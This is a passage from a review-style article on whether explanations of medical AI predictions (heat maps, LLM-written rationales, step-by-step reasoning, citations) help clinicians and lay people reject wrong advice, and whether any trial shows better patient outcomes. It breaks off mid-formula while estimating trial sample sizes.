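*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on respiratory failure, in which 259 clinicians received no explanations. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of treatment decisions fell by 12 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and by 9 points among those who had. The researchers did not test whether this difference was significant, and the group that had used such tools also included more physicians and more older clinicians.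 Taken at face value, the figures suggest that experience with these tools prevents only a small part of the loss in accuracy.

General experience with software differs from training in how to read a heat map. Researchers could test such training by giving it to half of a group of clinicians and then showing everyone the same biased model.

### Advice that looks wrong by itself

Intensive-care doctors were much better at rejecting bad advice in a simulated ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated a mannequin in six sepsis scenarios. In each, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw invented AI advice with four kinds of explanation, and chose again. The advice was safe in four scenarios and dangerous in two. The researchers then asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended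 treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or ask for a senior colleague's opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. In half of the unsafe scenarios, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried to talk them out of their decision, and succeeded only 5% of the time.

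The explanations probably weren't the main reason for this. Nagendran and colleagues analysed eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors. These doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, but almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that was not significant in such a small sample. Nor did they look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often when the advice was unsafe. The doctors had just chosen their own doses, and the unsafe advice involved extreme overdosing or underdosing, so many of them could presumably see the danger at once.

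The biased pneumonia model was harder to catch because its predictions were believable. Pneumonia is a reasonable diagnosis for an 84-year-old who is struggling to breathe, and only the heat map looked odd. Explanations would be most valuable for these errors, since doctors can catch an absurd dose without one. Every group in the simulation saw explanations, so it can't show whether they helped.

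Two studies offer some support for explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, a study of radiology reports, found that lay people who were wrong at first sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Everyone saw AI advice, which was wrong on 6 of the 24 images. Half could also open a card listing which part of the image to check and what signs to look for.

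When the advice was wrong, participants who had the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often than those without it (8.5 times versus 6.0) and spent longer on the X-ray (5.1 seconds versus 4.3). They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without the card. That difference is about nine decisions, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. Neither group did well, since guessing would reject half of the wrong advice in a yes-or-no task.

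The card also did not give the model's reasons, because the researchers had written the advice themselves. It worked more like a short checklist. If it does help, a hospital might get the same benefit by reminding doctors where to look for fluid, without explaining the AI.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit from explanations, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so it doesn't show whether people notice errors.

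### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Of the ten studies in Rosenbacke's review, five found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI, three found no effect, and two found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. None of the ten tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate, so the increases in trust were not necessarily improvements. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

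In one of the reviewed studies (Naiseh et al., 2023), 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept advice on chemotherapy prescriptions when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect advice. Explanations like these could raise clinicians' trust ratings in a survey and still lead them to write harmful prescriptions more often.

A better sign of success would be a wider gap between clinicians' ratings of correct and wrong advice. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians rated how helpful each recommendation was on a five-point scale. They rated correct advice 3.45 and wrong advice 3.38 without an explanation, and 3.54 and 3.48 with the feature-based explanation. Both ratings rose by about 0.1, which could be due to chance. The gap stayed almost the same, so the explanation did not seem to help clinicians tell correct advice from wrong.

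Earlier interviews by the same team suggest why explanations may fail to expose errors. Some physicians and pharmacists skipped the explanations because they seemed too complex, redundant or slow to read. Others misunderstood them, or used them only to confirm what they already thought. The team and its participants proposed remedies such as presenting an alternative view or asking the clinician to confirm a decision before it takes effect.

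### Withholding doubtful predictions

A system can withhold a doubtful prediction instead of explaining it, which is called selective prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this on clinicians. Their 259 participants first treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. The AI showed some participants all its predictions and withheld its wrong ones from others. In place of a withheld prediction, participants saw a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

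| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated patients who did not have the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat patients who had it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. Perhaps they took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. Jabbour and colleagues note that missed treatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure, so the gain in accuracy could be misleading.

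The test also favored the system, because the researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid the wrong ones, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and would show some of its errors.

### Warning people about errors

A warning is much simpler to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with students and online participants, none of them recruited as clinicians. Participants imagined they were doctors and diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. The simulated AI was always wrong about one kind of sample and right about the rest.

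In the first experiment, 175 students received different information about the AI. On the samples that the AI got wrong, students who were told nothing about its accuracy made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those who read that 80% of its recommendations were correct and 13% for those who read that 20% were wrong. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the difference between the last two groups was not significant.

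In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors on these samples from about 30% to 17%. After the researchers switched the AI off, people who had not been warned still made the AI's mistake more often than those who had (about 28% against 14%). In the third experiment, people who had been warned still made more errors than people who had worked without AI from the start.

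These results are encouraging, but participants could check the AI just by looking at the colours. A warning is less useful to a doctor who checks an X-ray carefully and still can't tell whether the model is right. People can also know how often a model is wrong without knowing which predictions are wrong. The students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true rate of 17%, yet they had followed its bad advice most often.

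Festor and colleagues told all the doctors in the sepsis simulation that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, so the experiment can't show whether this warning made them more careful.

### Finding the bias before doctors see it

In comments to The Hospitalist, Jabbour recommended that developers also look for biased behaviour before a model reaches the ward. For example, they can examine a pneumonia model's predictions for thousands of patients with known diagnoses and check whether errors are more common among those over 80.

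## Are explanations written by language models any better?

Explanations written by language models have not proved reliably better than heat maps or lists of factors. Step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' diagnoses in one experiment, but in others fluent text made lay people and non-specialist doctors more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### A reason for any answer

A heat map comes from a calculation on the model that made the prediction, but a written explanation can come from a different model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, trained their own networks to diagnose skin conditions from photographs and used a separate model, GPT-4V, to write the explanations. They gave GPT-4V the photograph and the network's diagnosis and asked it to explain that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the network's calculations, so its text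 couldn't describe them. If it had been given the opposite diagnosis, it would presumably have argued for that instead.

The instructions also made the text one-sided, so readers saw points in favour of the diagnosis and none against it. For moles, GPT-4V had to follow a standard melanoma checklist (asymmetry, irregular border, uneven colour and so on), skip any sign without visual evidence, and list only signs it was certain of. In one case, the network misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, and the text described the mole as asymmetric. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely included invented signs but often included ambiguous ones.

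The connection between the reasoning and the answer is closer when one model writes both. A reasoning model produces intermediate text first, and that text affects its answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text still may not represent how the model arrived at its answer. Many products also show users only a summary of the text, or a label such as "analysing".

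Lack and colleagues argue that text laid out in steps resembles human reasoning, so people come to see the system as something they could defer to, and they do defer if they also believe it knows more than they do. People soon learn to distrust a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long it will take, but a fluent answer seems to discourage them from checking. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons. Their argument is a good reason for suspicion, but it is conceptual, and only experiments can show how the text affects decisions.

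### Lay people judging moles

In the first of two experiments by Xu and colleagues, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. The network was right on ten of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the network's diagnosis and its confidence, and the others added a heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or GPT-4V's text.

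Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change for each display in percentage points, as reported in the December 2025 preprint. When *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, Xu gave matching figures for written text in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department.

| What people saw | Network right | Network wrong | All images |
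|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the diagnosis alone, the text added 4.8 points when the network was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. The extra loss was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the four displays were not.

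Whether the text helps overall depends on how accurate the network is. When the network got ten of twelve diagnoses right, the text raised people's accuracy by 2.9 points. If people responded the same way to a network that was right only half the time, the text would lower their accuracy by about a point. It would neither help nor hurt overall if the network were right about 58% of the time.

With AI, accuracy improved mostly on harmless moles, where it rose by about 11 points. Half of the photographs showed melanomas, so accuracy on those could have risen by only about one point.

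People seemed to accept a correct diagnosis even when the text explaining it was poor. Three dermatologists had rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the network was right, people who saw poorly rated text did about 12 points better than people who saw poorly rated heat maps, and 9 points better than those who saw poorly rated similar images. When the network was wrong, the text also weakened the match between people's confidence and their accuracy.

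Lay people are the intended users of a skin-checking app, so this experiment is close to task-grounded. But unlike real users, the participants judged strangers' moles and didn't have to decide whether to see a doctor.

Xu and colleagues suggest that tools for the public might show similar images instead of text, because comparing images takes active effort. Their results offer little support for this, since similar images also led to a larger loss than the diagnosis alone when the network was wrong. Xu also suggested to Columbia DBMI that a health tool should tell people when not to rely on its answer and help them prepare questions for their doctor.

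### Primary care physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task. They looked at photographs of rashes and other skin conditions, without patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The network was right in about 79% of cases.

Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. This figure rose by about 26 percentage points for physicians who saw the prediction alone and by about 18 points for those who also saw the text. The 8-point difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and its confidence interval runs from 21 points worse with the text to 4 points better.

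Zewe was more definite in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writing that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". That is true on average, but the experiment doesn't establish that the text made physicians perform worse.

Physicians left much of the network's help unused. With AI, their three diagnoses included the correct one about 60% of the time, but they listed it first about 33% of the time. Many apparently added the network's suggestion to their list without putting it first.

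Xu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions had almost no effect on physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, and describe the physicians as resilient. But accuracy couldn't fall far from 11.5%. Only physicians who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a recorded answer that it could change. If they were about as accurate on the cases with wrong advice as on the others, they gave only about 20 correct initial answers that the advice could have changed, or roughly five for each display.

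Accuracy also doesn't reflect one kind of over-reliance. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the network's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. The patient might then get a different wrong treatment.

To test whether expertise protected the physicians, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. They called participants deferential if they were right only on cases that the network also got right. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as experience with skin disease, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037).

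This measure doesn't distinguish deferring to the AI from finding the cases hard. If the AI gave wrong advice on two cases, someone with an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each correctly would get both wrong about 78% of the time without even looking at the advice, and would then usually be counted as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would be counted as deferential more often, even if they deferred no more than physicians did. Expertise probably helps people reject bad advice, but this is weak evidence for it.

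The text did help physicians in one measurable way, by making their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written text, compared with 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). When the network was wrong, confidence and accuracy also matched better with text than with the other displays. This could be useful because a physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist. The finding needs repeating, though, because the higher correlation comes from only about 26 physicians, judging from its p-value, and the comparison with unaided work can't show whether the improvement came from the text or from the prediction.

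### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report the most favourable result for written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In late 2025, they asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One group worked without GPT-4, and the other three each saw a different kind of output from it: its ordinary answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

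| | Radiologists | GPT-4's accuracy | Gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 percentage points larger than the gain with the ordinary answer (12.2 − 5.0; 95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040). That difference is one of the largest benefits of an explanation in any experiment with clinicians, but for three reasons it may not be due to the explanation alone.

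First, GPT-4's advice was more accurate when it gave step-by-step reasoning (16 of the 20 cases correct) than when it gave its ordinary answer (15 correct). The radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, so the extra correct answer could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points, or less if many of them would have diagnosed that patient correctly anyway.

The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they used a statistical model to adjust for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage (p = 0.016). They also looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were either correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the ordinary answer, a difference that was not significant. This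 second comparison controls for correctness more directly, but it leaves out many cases.

Second, the ordinary answer could itself include an explanation. In the paper's example, it summarised the findings and linked them to the diagnosis. Ordinary answers averaged 63 words, slightly longer than the description of the patient, and step-by-step answers averaged 189. For at least some patients, the experiment therefore compared a short explanation with a long one, so it may have underestimated what an explanation adds to a diagnosis alone.

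Third, the groups of radiologists were small, and differences between them may have contributed to the advantage over the ordinary answer. That advantage was no longer significant at the usual 5% level after the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists being able to use the reasoning to spot GPT-4's mistakes. The table below shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. It doesn't support this claim when the reasoning is compared with the ordinary answer.

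| | Diagnosis right, explanation right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 90% | 81% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 88% | 75% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91% | 94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often whether the model gave an ordinary answer or step-by-step reasoning. The main difference was that step-by-step reasoning led them to accept correct diagnoses more often when the explanation contained errors. This made them more accurate, but it isn't what one would expect if they were checking each step.

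When the first of the five listed diagnoses was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer most of the time. A doctor might expect the list to have the opposite effect, since doctors consider several possibilities to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. The wrong answers came from partly different cases in each group, so some of the gap between groups may reflect how tempting those particular errors were.

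GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists would have scored higher by always following it. This is another reason not to attribute the gain to the radiologists getting better at spotting errors. They rated all three formats about equally helpful.

### Text and heat maps on chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text explanations directly with heat maps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a heat map, with text, or with both. The order of the displays was random, and the AI was right on 70% of the X-rays.

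A network trained on sentences from hospital radiology reports generated the text. It used the predicted finding and its own representation of the image, so its text was more closely tied to the prediction than GPT-4V's was in the skin experiments. But the network still generated text to support a finding it had already predicted.

Participants were similarly accurate with all four displays over the full set of X-rays. When the AI was wrong, they were about 6 points less accurate with text than with heat maps, and 7 points less accurate than with both together. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text and 63.8% on average with the other displays.

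Explanations with accurate content were often the most dangerous. Three radiologists rated how much correct information each explanation contained. When the AI's finding was wrong but its explanation scored relatively well, participants were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. For example, an explanation could correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Similarly, in the antidepressant experiment, a list of true facts about the patient did nothing to expose a poor choice of drug.

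Combining text with a heat map raised accuracy by about 6 points over no explanation when good explanations came with correct findings and poor ones with wrong findings. But a doctor at work doesn't know whether a case is one of these. Over all the X-rays, the combined display made no significant difference, so its benefit in some cases must have been small or offset by harm in others.

Participants liked the text explanations most. About 78% ranked them first or second of the four displays, while a similar share ranked heat maps third or last. Participants also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, though both were equally accurate. They spent 43 seconds per X-ray with text, compared with 36 seconds without an explanation.

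### Citations that seem to support the answer

Citations let readers check the source instead of trusting a persuasive argument. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, the 46 physicians had to rate whether each cited passage supported the language model's answer before they could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The reliance ratios given earlier for this study conceal a large difference between answers with and without a citation that the physician judged supportive.

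| | No supportive citation | At least one supportive citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Kept a correct first answer despite wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Chanda and colleagues write that perceived support increased the adoption of correct advice and reduced resistance to wrong advice. The experiment can't show that the citations caused either change, because the physicians judged for themselves which citations were supportive, after seeing the model's answer. A physician who was unsure of her own answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change her mind. The figures in the second row also come from only 48 decisions.

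Paying attention to the citations was reasonable. Among questions that three physicians rated, the model was right 93% of the time when at least two of them found a supportive citation and 66% of the time otherwise. The table also shows that physicians could have relied on supported answers even more. In 144 decisions, a supportive citation was present and either the physician or the model, but not both, was right at first. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 101 of these, but would have been right in 121 if they had always switched to the model's answer.

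The risk comes from the rare supported answers that are wrong. A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question. The physicians had to read and rate every passage, with the relevant sentences highlighted, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers. People who use such tools in daily life probably check far less. According to a figure cited by Lack and colleagues, under 1% of people click through from Google's AI summaries to a source.

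Chanda and colleagues suggest that a system could warn users when its search finds little relevant evidence, or distinguish sources that establish an answer from those that only cover the same subject. They also propose an experiment to test whether citations themselves change physicians' decisions, by pairing correct and incorrect answers with supportive, merely relevant, contradictory or no sources.

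### Who should answer first?

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Half the participants answered first and then saw the AI's output. The other half saw the output from the start, then reconsidered each answer with it hidden, so that everyone answered twice.

The order made almost no difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by 0.5 points among lay people (p = 0.650) and 2 points among physicians (p = 0.572). According to the preprint's abstract, however, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI describes the order as mattering almost as much as the user's expertise.

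The stronger claims rely on the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, this share was about 8 percentage points higher when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant after adjustment. Among physicians who saw written text, it was 19 points higher, the largest increase for any display. But the 153 physicians were divided among eight groups of about 19, so the difference is three or four people. The measure is also flawed, as described above, because a person can count as deferential without deferring.

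Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians answer before seeing the model's advice, to preserve their independent judgment. Spitzer and colleagues lean towards showing the advice first, citing research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Both positions may be partly right, since early advice probably has more influence whether it is right or wrong. Answering first would then protect clinicians from an unreliable model but reduce the help they get from a good one.

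### Why the results differ

These experiments disagree partly because their readers differed in what they could check. Spitzer and colleagues' example describes a woman with a painful, long-blind eye, a mass behind it and tumours in her liver, and the reasoning connects these facts to melanoma of the eye. A radiologist can find each fact in the case description and knows whether such tumours spread to the liver. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border can look at the border, but doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be. In the experiments with students, written rationales likewise helped with verbal reasoning questions but not with visual puzzles.

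This could also explain why adding a heat map to the text helped when the AI misread a chest X-ray. The text names a sign, and the map shows where to look for it. If the map covers healthy lung, the reader has a reason to doubt the text. This is only a possibility, because heat maps alone did little to protect clinicians from a biased model in the experiment on respiratory failure.

Being able to check a claim isn't enough to catch a wrong answer if the claim is true but inconclusive, as when an explanation cites an ambiguous sign on a mole or a textbook passage that is relevant but doesn't settle the question. The reader also has to know what else could explain the same evidence. An explanation that included the evidence against its answer might help, but none of these experiments tested one.

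Expertise ought to matter for the same reason, but the evidence is less consistent than the publicity for the skin experiments suggests. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, step-by-step reasoning seemed to help both general radiologists and specialists working on cases in their own field. In the study of citations, 33 of the 46 physicians had at least four years of experience after training, but the group abandoned most of its correct answers when a wrong answer seemed to have support.

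The effect of text also depends on the model's accuracy, because text usually made people accept more advice, which raises their accuracy when most of the advice is good. The GPT-4 models in the skin and radiology experiments date from early 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes. In the break-even calculation for moles, the same text from a network that was right 95% of the time would add about 4 percentage points to lay people's accuracy, up from 2.9 in the experiment. In the 5% of cases where the network was wrong, people would still be 6.5 points less likely to get the right answer than if they had seen the wrong diagnosis without text.

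## Have explanations improved patient outcomes?

No published trial seems to have shown that an explanation improved a patient's outcome. Searches in early December 2026 found no trial that compared patient outcomes when some patients, clinicians or wards received a prediction with an explanation and others received the same prediction alone. Two searches covered open-access papers in PubMed from 2023 onwards, one covered preprints from 2024 onwards, and one was a web search for entries on the US trial register ClinicalTrials.gov. The searches could have missed older papers, paywalled papers and, because none queried a register directly, trials that are still running.

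Researchers were still asking for such comparisons in September 2026. Stan and colleagues want studies to compare people's performance with and without explanations of the same predictions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) proposes three groups: one that sees only the prediction, one that also sees an explanation, and one that sees both and a statement of uncertainty.

Existing trials mostly answer a different question, which is whether care with a whole AI system is better than care without it.

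### What the reviews count

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the largest review of these trials. It covers 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023 and groups them by what they compared.

| Comparison | Trials | Favourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with AI and clinicians without it | 58 | 48 |
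| AI and routine care | 20 | 16 |
| AI alone and clinicians | 8 | 6 |
| **Total** | **86** | **70** |

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an explanation. A trial with extra groups could have made such a comparison without the table showing it, but the review doesn't mention any.

Most of the trials also did not use a patient outcome as their main measure. In 46 of the 86 (54%), the main measure was diagnostic performance, such as how many polyps doctors found, and in 7 (8%) it was a change in clinicians' decisions. The other 33 (38%) measured how well staff managed patients' care, or patients' behaviour and symptoms. Some of those measures matter directly to patients, such as pain after surgery, but others are steps that may lead to better outcomes, such as whether patients followed up a referral for eye disease. The share of trials that mainly measured patient outcomes is therefore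 probably well below 38%.

An earlier review, *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict this, reporting that 34 of 41 trials (83%) had clinical outcome measures. But that figure includes trials that measured how many polyps doctors found, which is not the same as measuring whether cancer was prevented. A newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), covers 54 trials from 2017 to 2025, fewer than Han and colleagues covered.

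There is even less evidence on deaths. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, found nine studies of AI tools in live use, six of them randomised. The tools fairly consistently improved process measures such as the time to antibiotics. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. The review included only studies that compared the tool with usual care, a non-AI alert, or a period or site without the tool. It would have excluded a trial that compared only a prediction with and without its explanation, so the absence of such trials from the review is weak evidence that none exist.

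Regulators do not require this evidence either. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the researchers relied on links in the agency's documents to find the registrations.

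*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of how clinicians work with AI, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. Only 4 of the 26 studies of treatment decisions judged success by patient outcomes.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) shows why a benefit from an AI system can't be credited to its explanations. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI in the control group, while radiologists in the other group worked with an AI system called Transpara.

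The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result, before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer numbers in the table come from the published rates.

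| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031), and it came mainly from the 76 extra cancers radiologists found rather than from the 11 fewer interval cancers.

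Some of the extra cancers might be overdiagnoses, meaning they would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues' findings are somewhat reassuring, because most were small invasive cancers and the lowest grade of non-invasive cancer did not increase. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

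According to the first report (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*), radiologists saw a risk score from 1 to 10 for every mammogram in the AI group. For the roughly 30% of mammograms that scored 8 or above, the software could also mark suspicious areas and score each one. Radiologists first read the images without the marks, then turned the marks on at the end. The marks partly explain the overall score because they show where the software found something suspicious, but their main purpose is to help radiologists find cancers.

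The marks were only one of several differences between the groups. The score also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, with one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. Radiologists also had instructions to call back women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The rule about the number of readers accounts for nearly all the saved work. About a tenth of mammograms scored 10, so the AI group should have needed roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%, which is close to the actual cut of 44%.

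The reason more cancers were found is harder to identify. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. Two radiologists read mammograms with that score in both groups of the trial, so any extra cancers found among them could be due to the score, the instruction to call women back, or the marks. Separating these effects would require a third group with the same scores and rules but no marks. Recording each radiologist's decision just before and just after turning the marks on would be easier, but would only partly answer the question.

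### Tools that listed their reasons

At least one randomised trial has tested a tool that displayed the factors contributing to its predictions, and the trial found no benefit. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) studied 76 people in Berlin whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly. For 36 of them, doctors could open a tab in the electronic record showing the patient's risk of losing the kidney within a year and five features behind the score. The other 40 received usual care.

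The researchers hoped that a high score would prompt doctors to discuss the options if the kidney failed, such as dialysis or another transplant. After a year, 39% of patients in the AI group and 40% in the control group remembered such a conversation. Three patients in the AI group and seven in the control group lost their kidney, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model's predictions seem to have been accurate. Its area under the curve was 0.92 among the trial's patients, though only ten of them lost a kidney. But doctors rarely looked at the tool. One reported using it at every visit, and the others at no more than 30% of visits. They said that the score had no immediate consequence for treatment, that they lacked time, that the tool was in a separate tab, and that it didn't alert them when a risk was high.

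The trial therefore provides little evidence about explanations, because doctors seldom saw them. It does show that adding reasons to a score doesn't by itself get doctors to use the score. It was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The researchers had planned for 122 patients and expected only 10% to 15% of the control group to have the conversation. If the true rate under usual care is 40%, the confidence interval is consistent with a rate of about 18% to 64% with the tool.

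Results are more encouraging for COMPOSER, a sepsis model whose alerts list the top reasons for its prediction. Boussina and colleagues compared patients before and after two emergency departments began using it, and estimated that in-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. But the departments introduced the prediction, the alert, the nurse's response form and the list of reasons together, and other aspects of care may have changed over the same period, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

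A prediction can also help patients when staff aren't shown the reasons behind it. In a trial at a US cancer clinic, a model identified patients with more than a 10% risk of needing emergency or hospital care during radiotherapy. The clinic randomly assigned these patients to either the usual weekly check-up or two a week. According to Hong, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare provider evaluation of machine learning-directed care*, the extra check-ups cut the share who needed emergency or hospital care from 22.3% to 12.3%. Only 51% of the staff they surveyed knew which of their patients were in the twice-weekly group, and 3% said the study had changed their care in any other way. The clinic had tied the extra check-ups to the prediction, so the benefit didn't depend on persuading a doctor to act on it.

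Attaching an action to a prediction doesn't always work, because doctors may accept the prediction but doubt the action. VUMC News' *AI predicts blood clot risk in hospitalized children* (2023) describes CLOT, a randomised trial in which doctors worried that the treatment to prevent clots might cause a major bleed. Explaining why a child was at high risk of clots would not have answered that worry. Likewise, in Parikh and colleagues' study, oncologists accepted better survival estimates but hardly changed their referrals to palliative care.

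### How many patients would a trial need?

Even a well-designed trial would need a very large number of patients to detect a small effect on deaths. Suppose 10% of patients die under usual care, 9% die when doctors see a prediction, and 8.8% die when doctors also see an explanation. Adding the explanation saves two more lives per 1,000 patients than the prediction alone.

A standard approximation gives the number of patients for each group:

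patients per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

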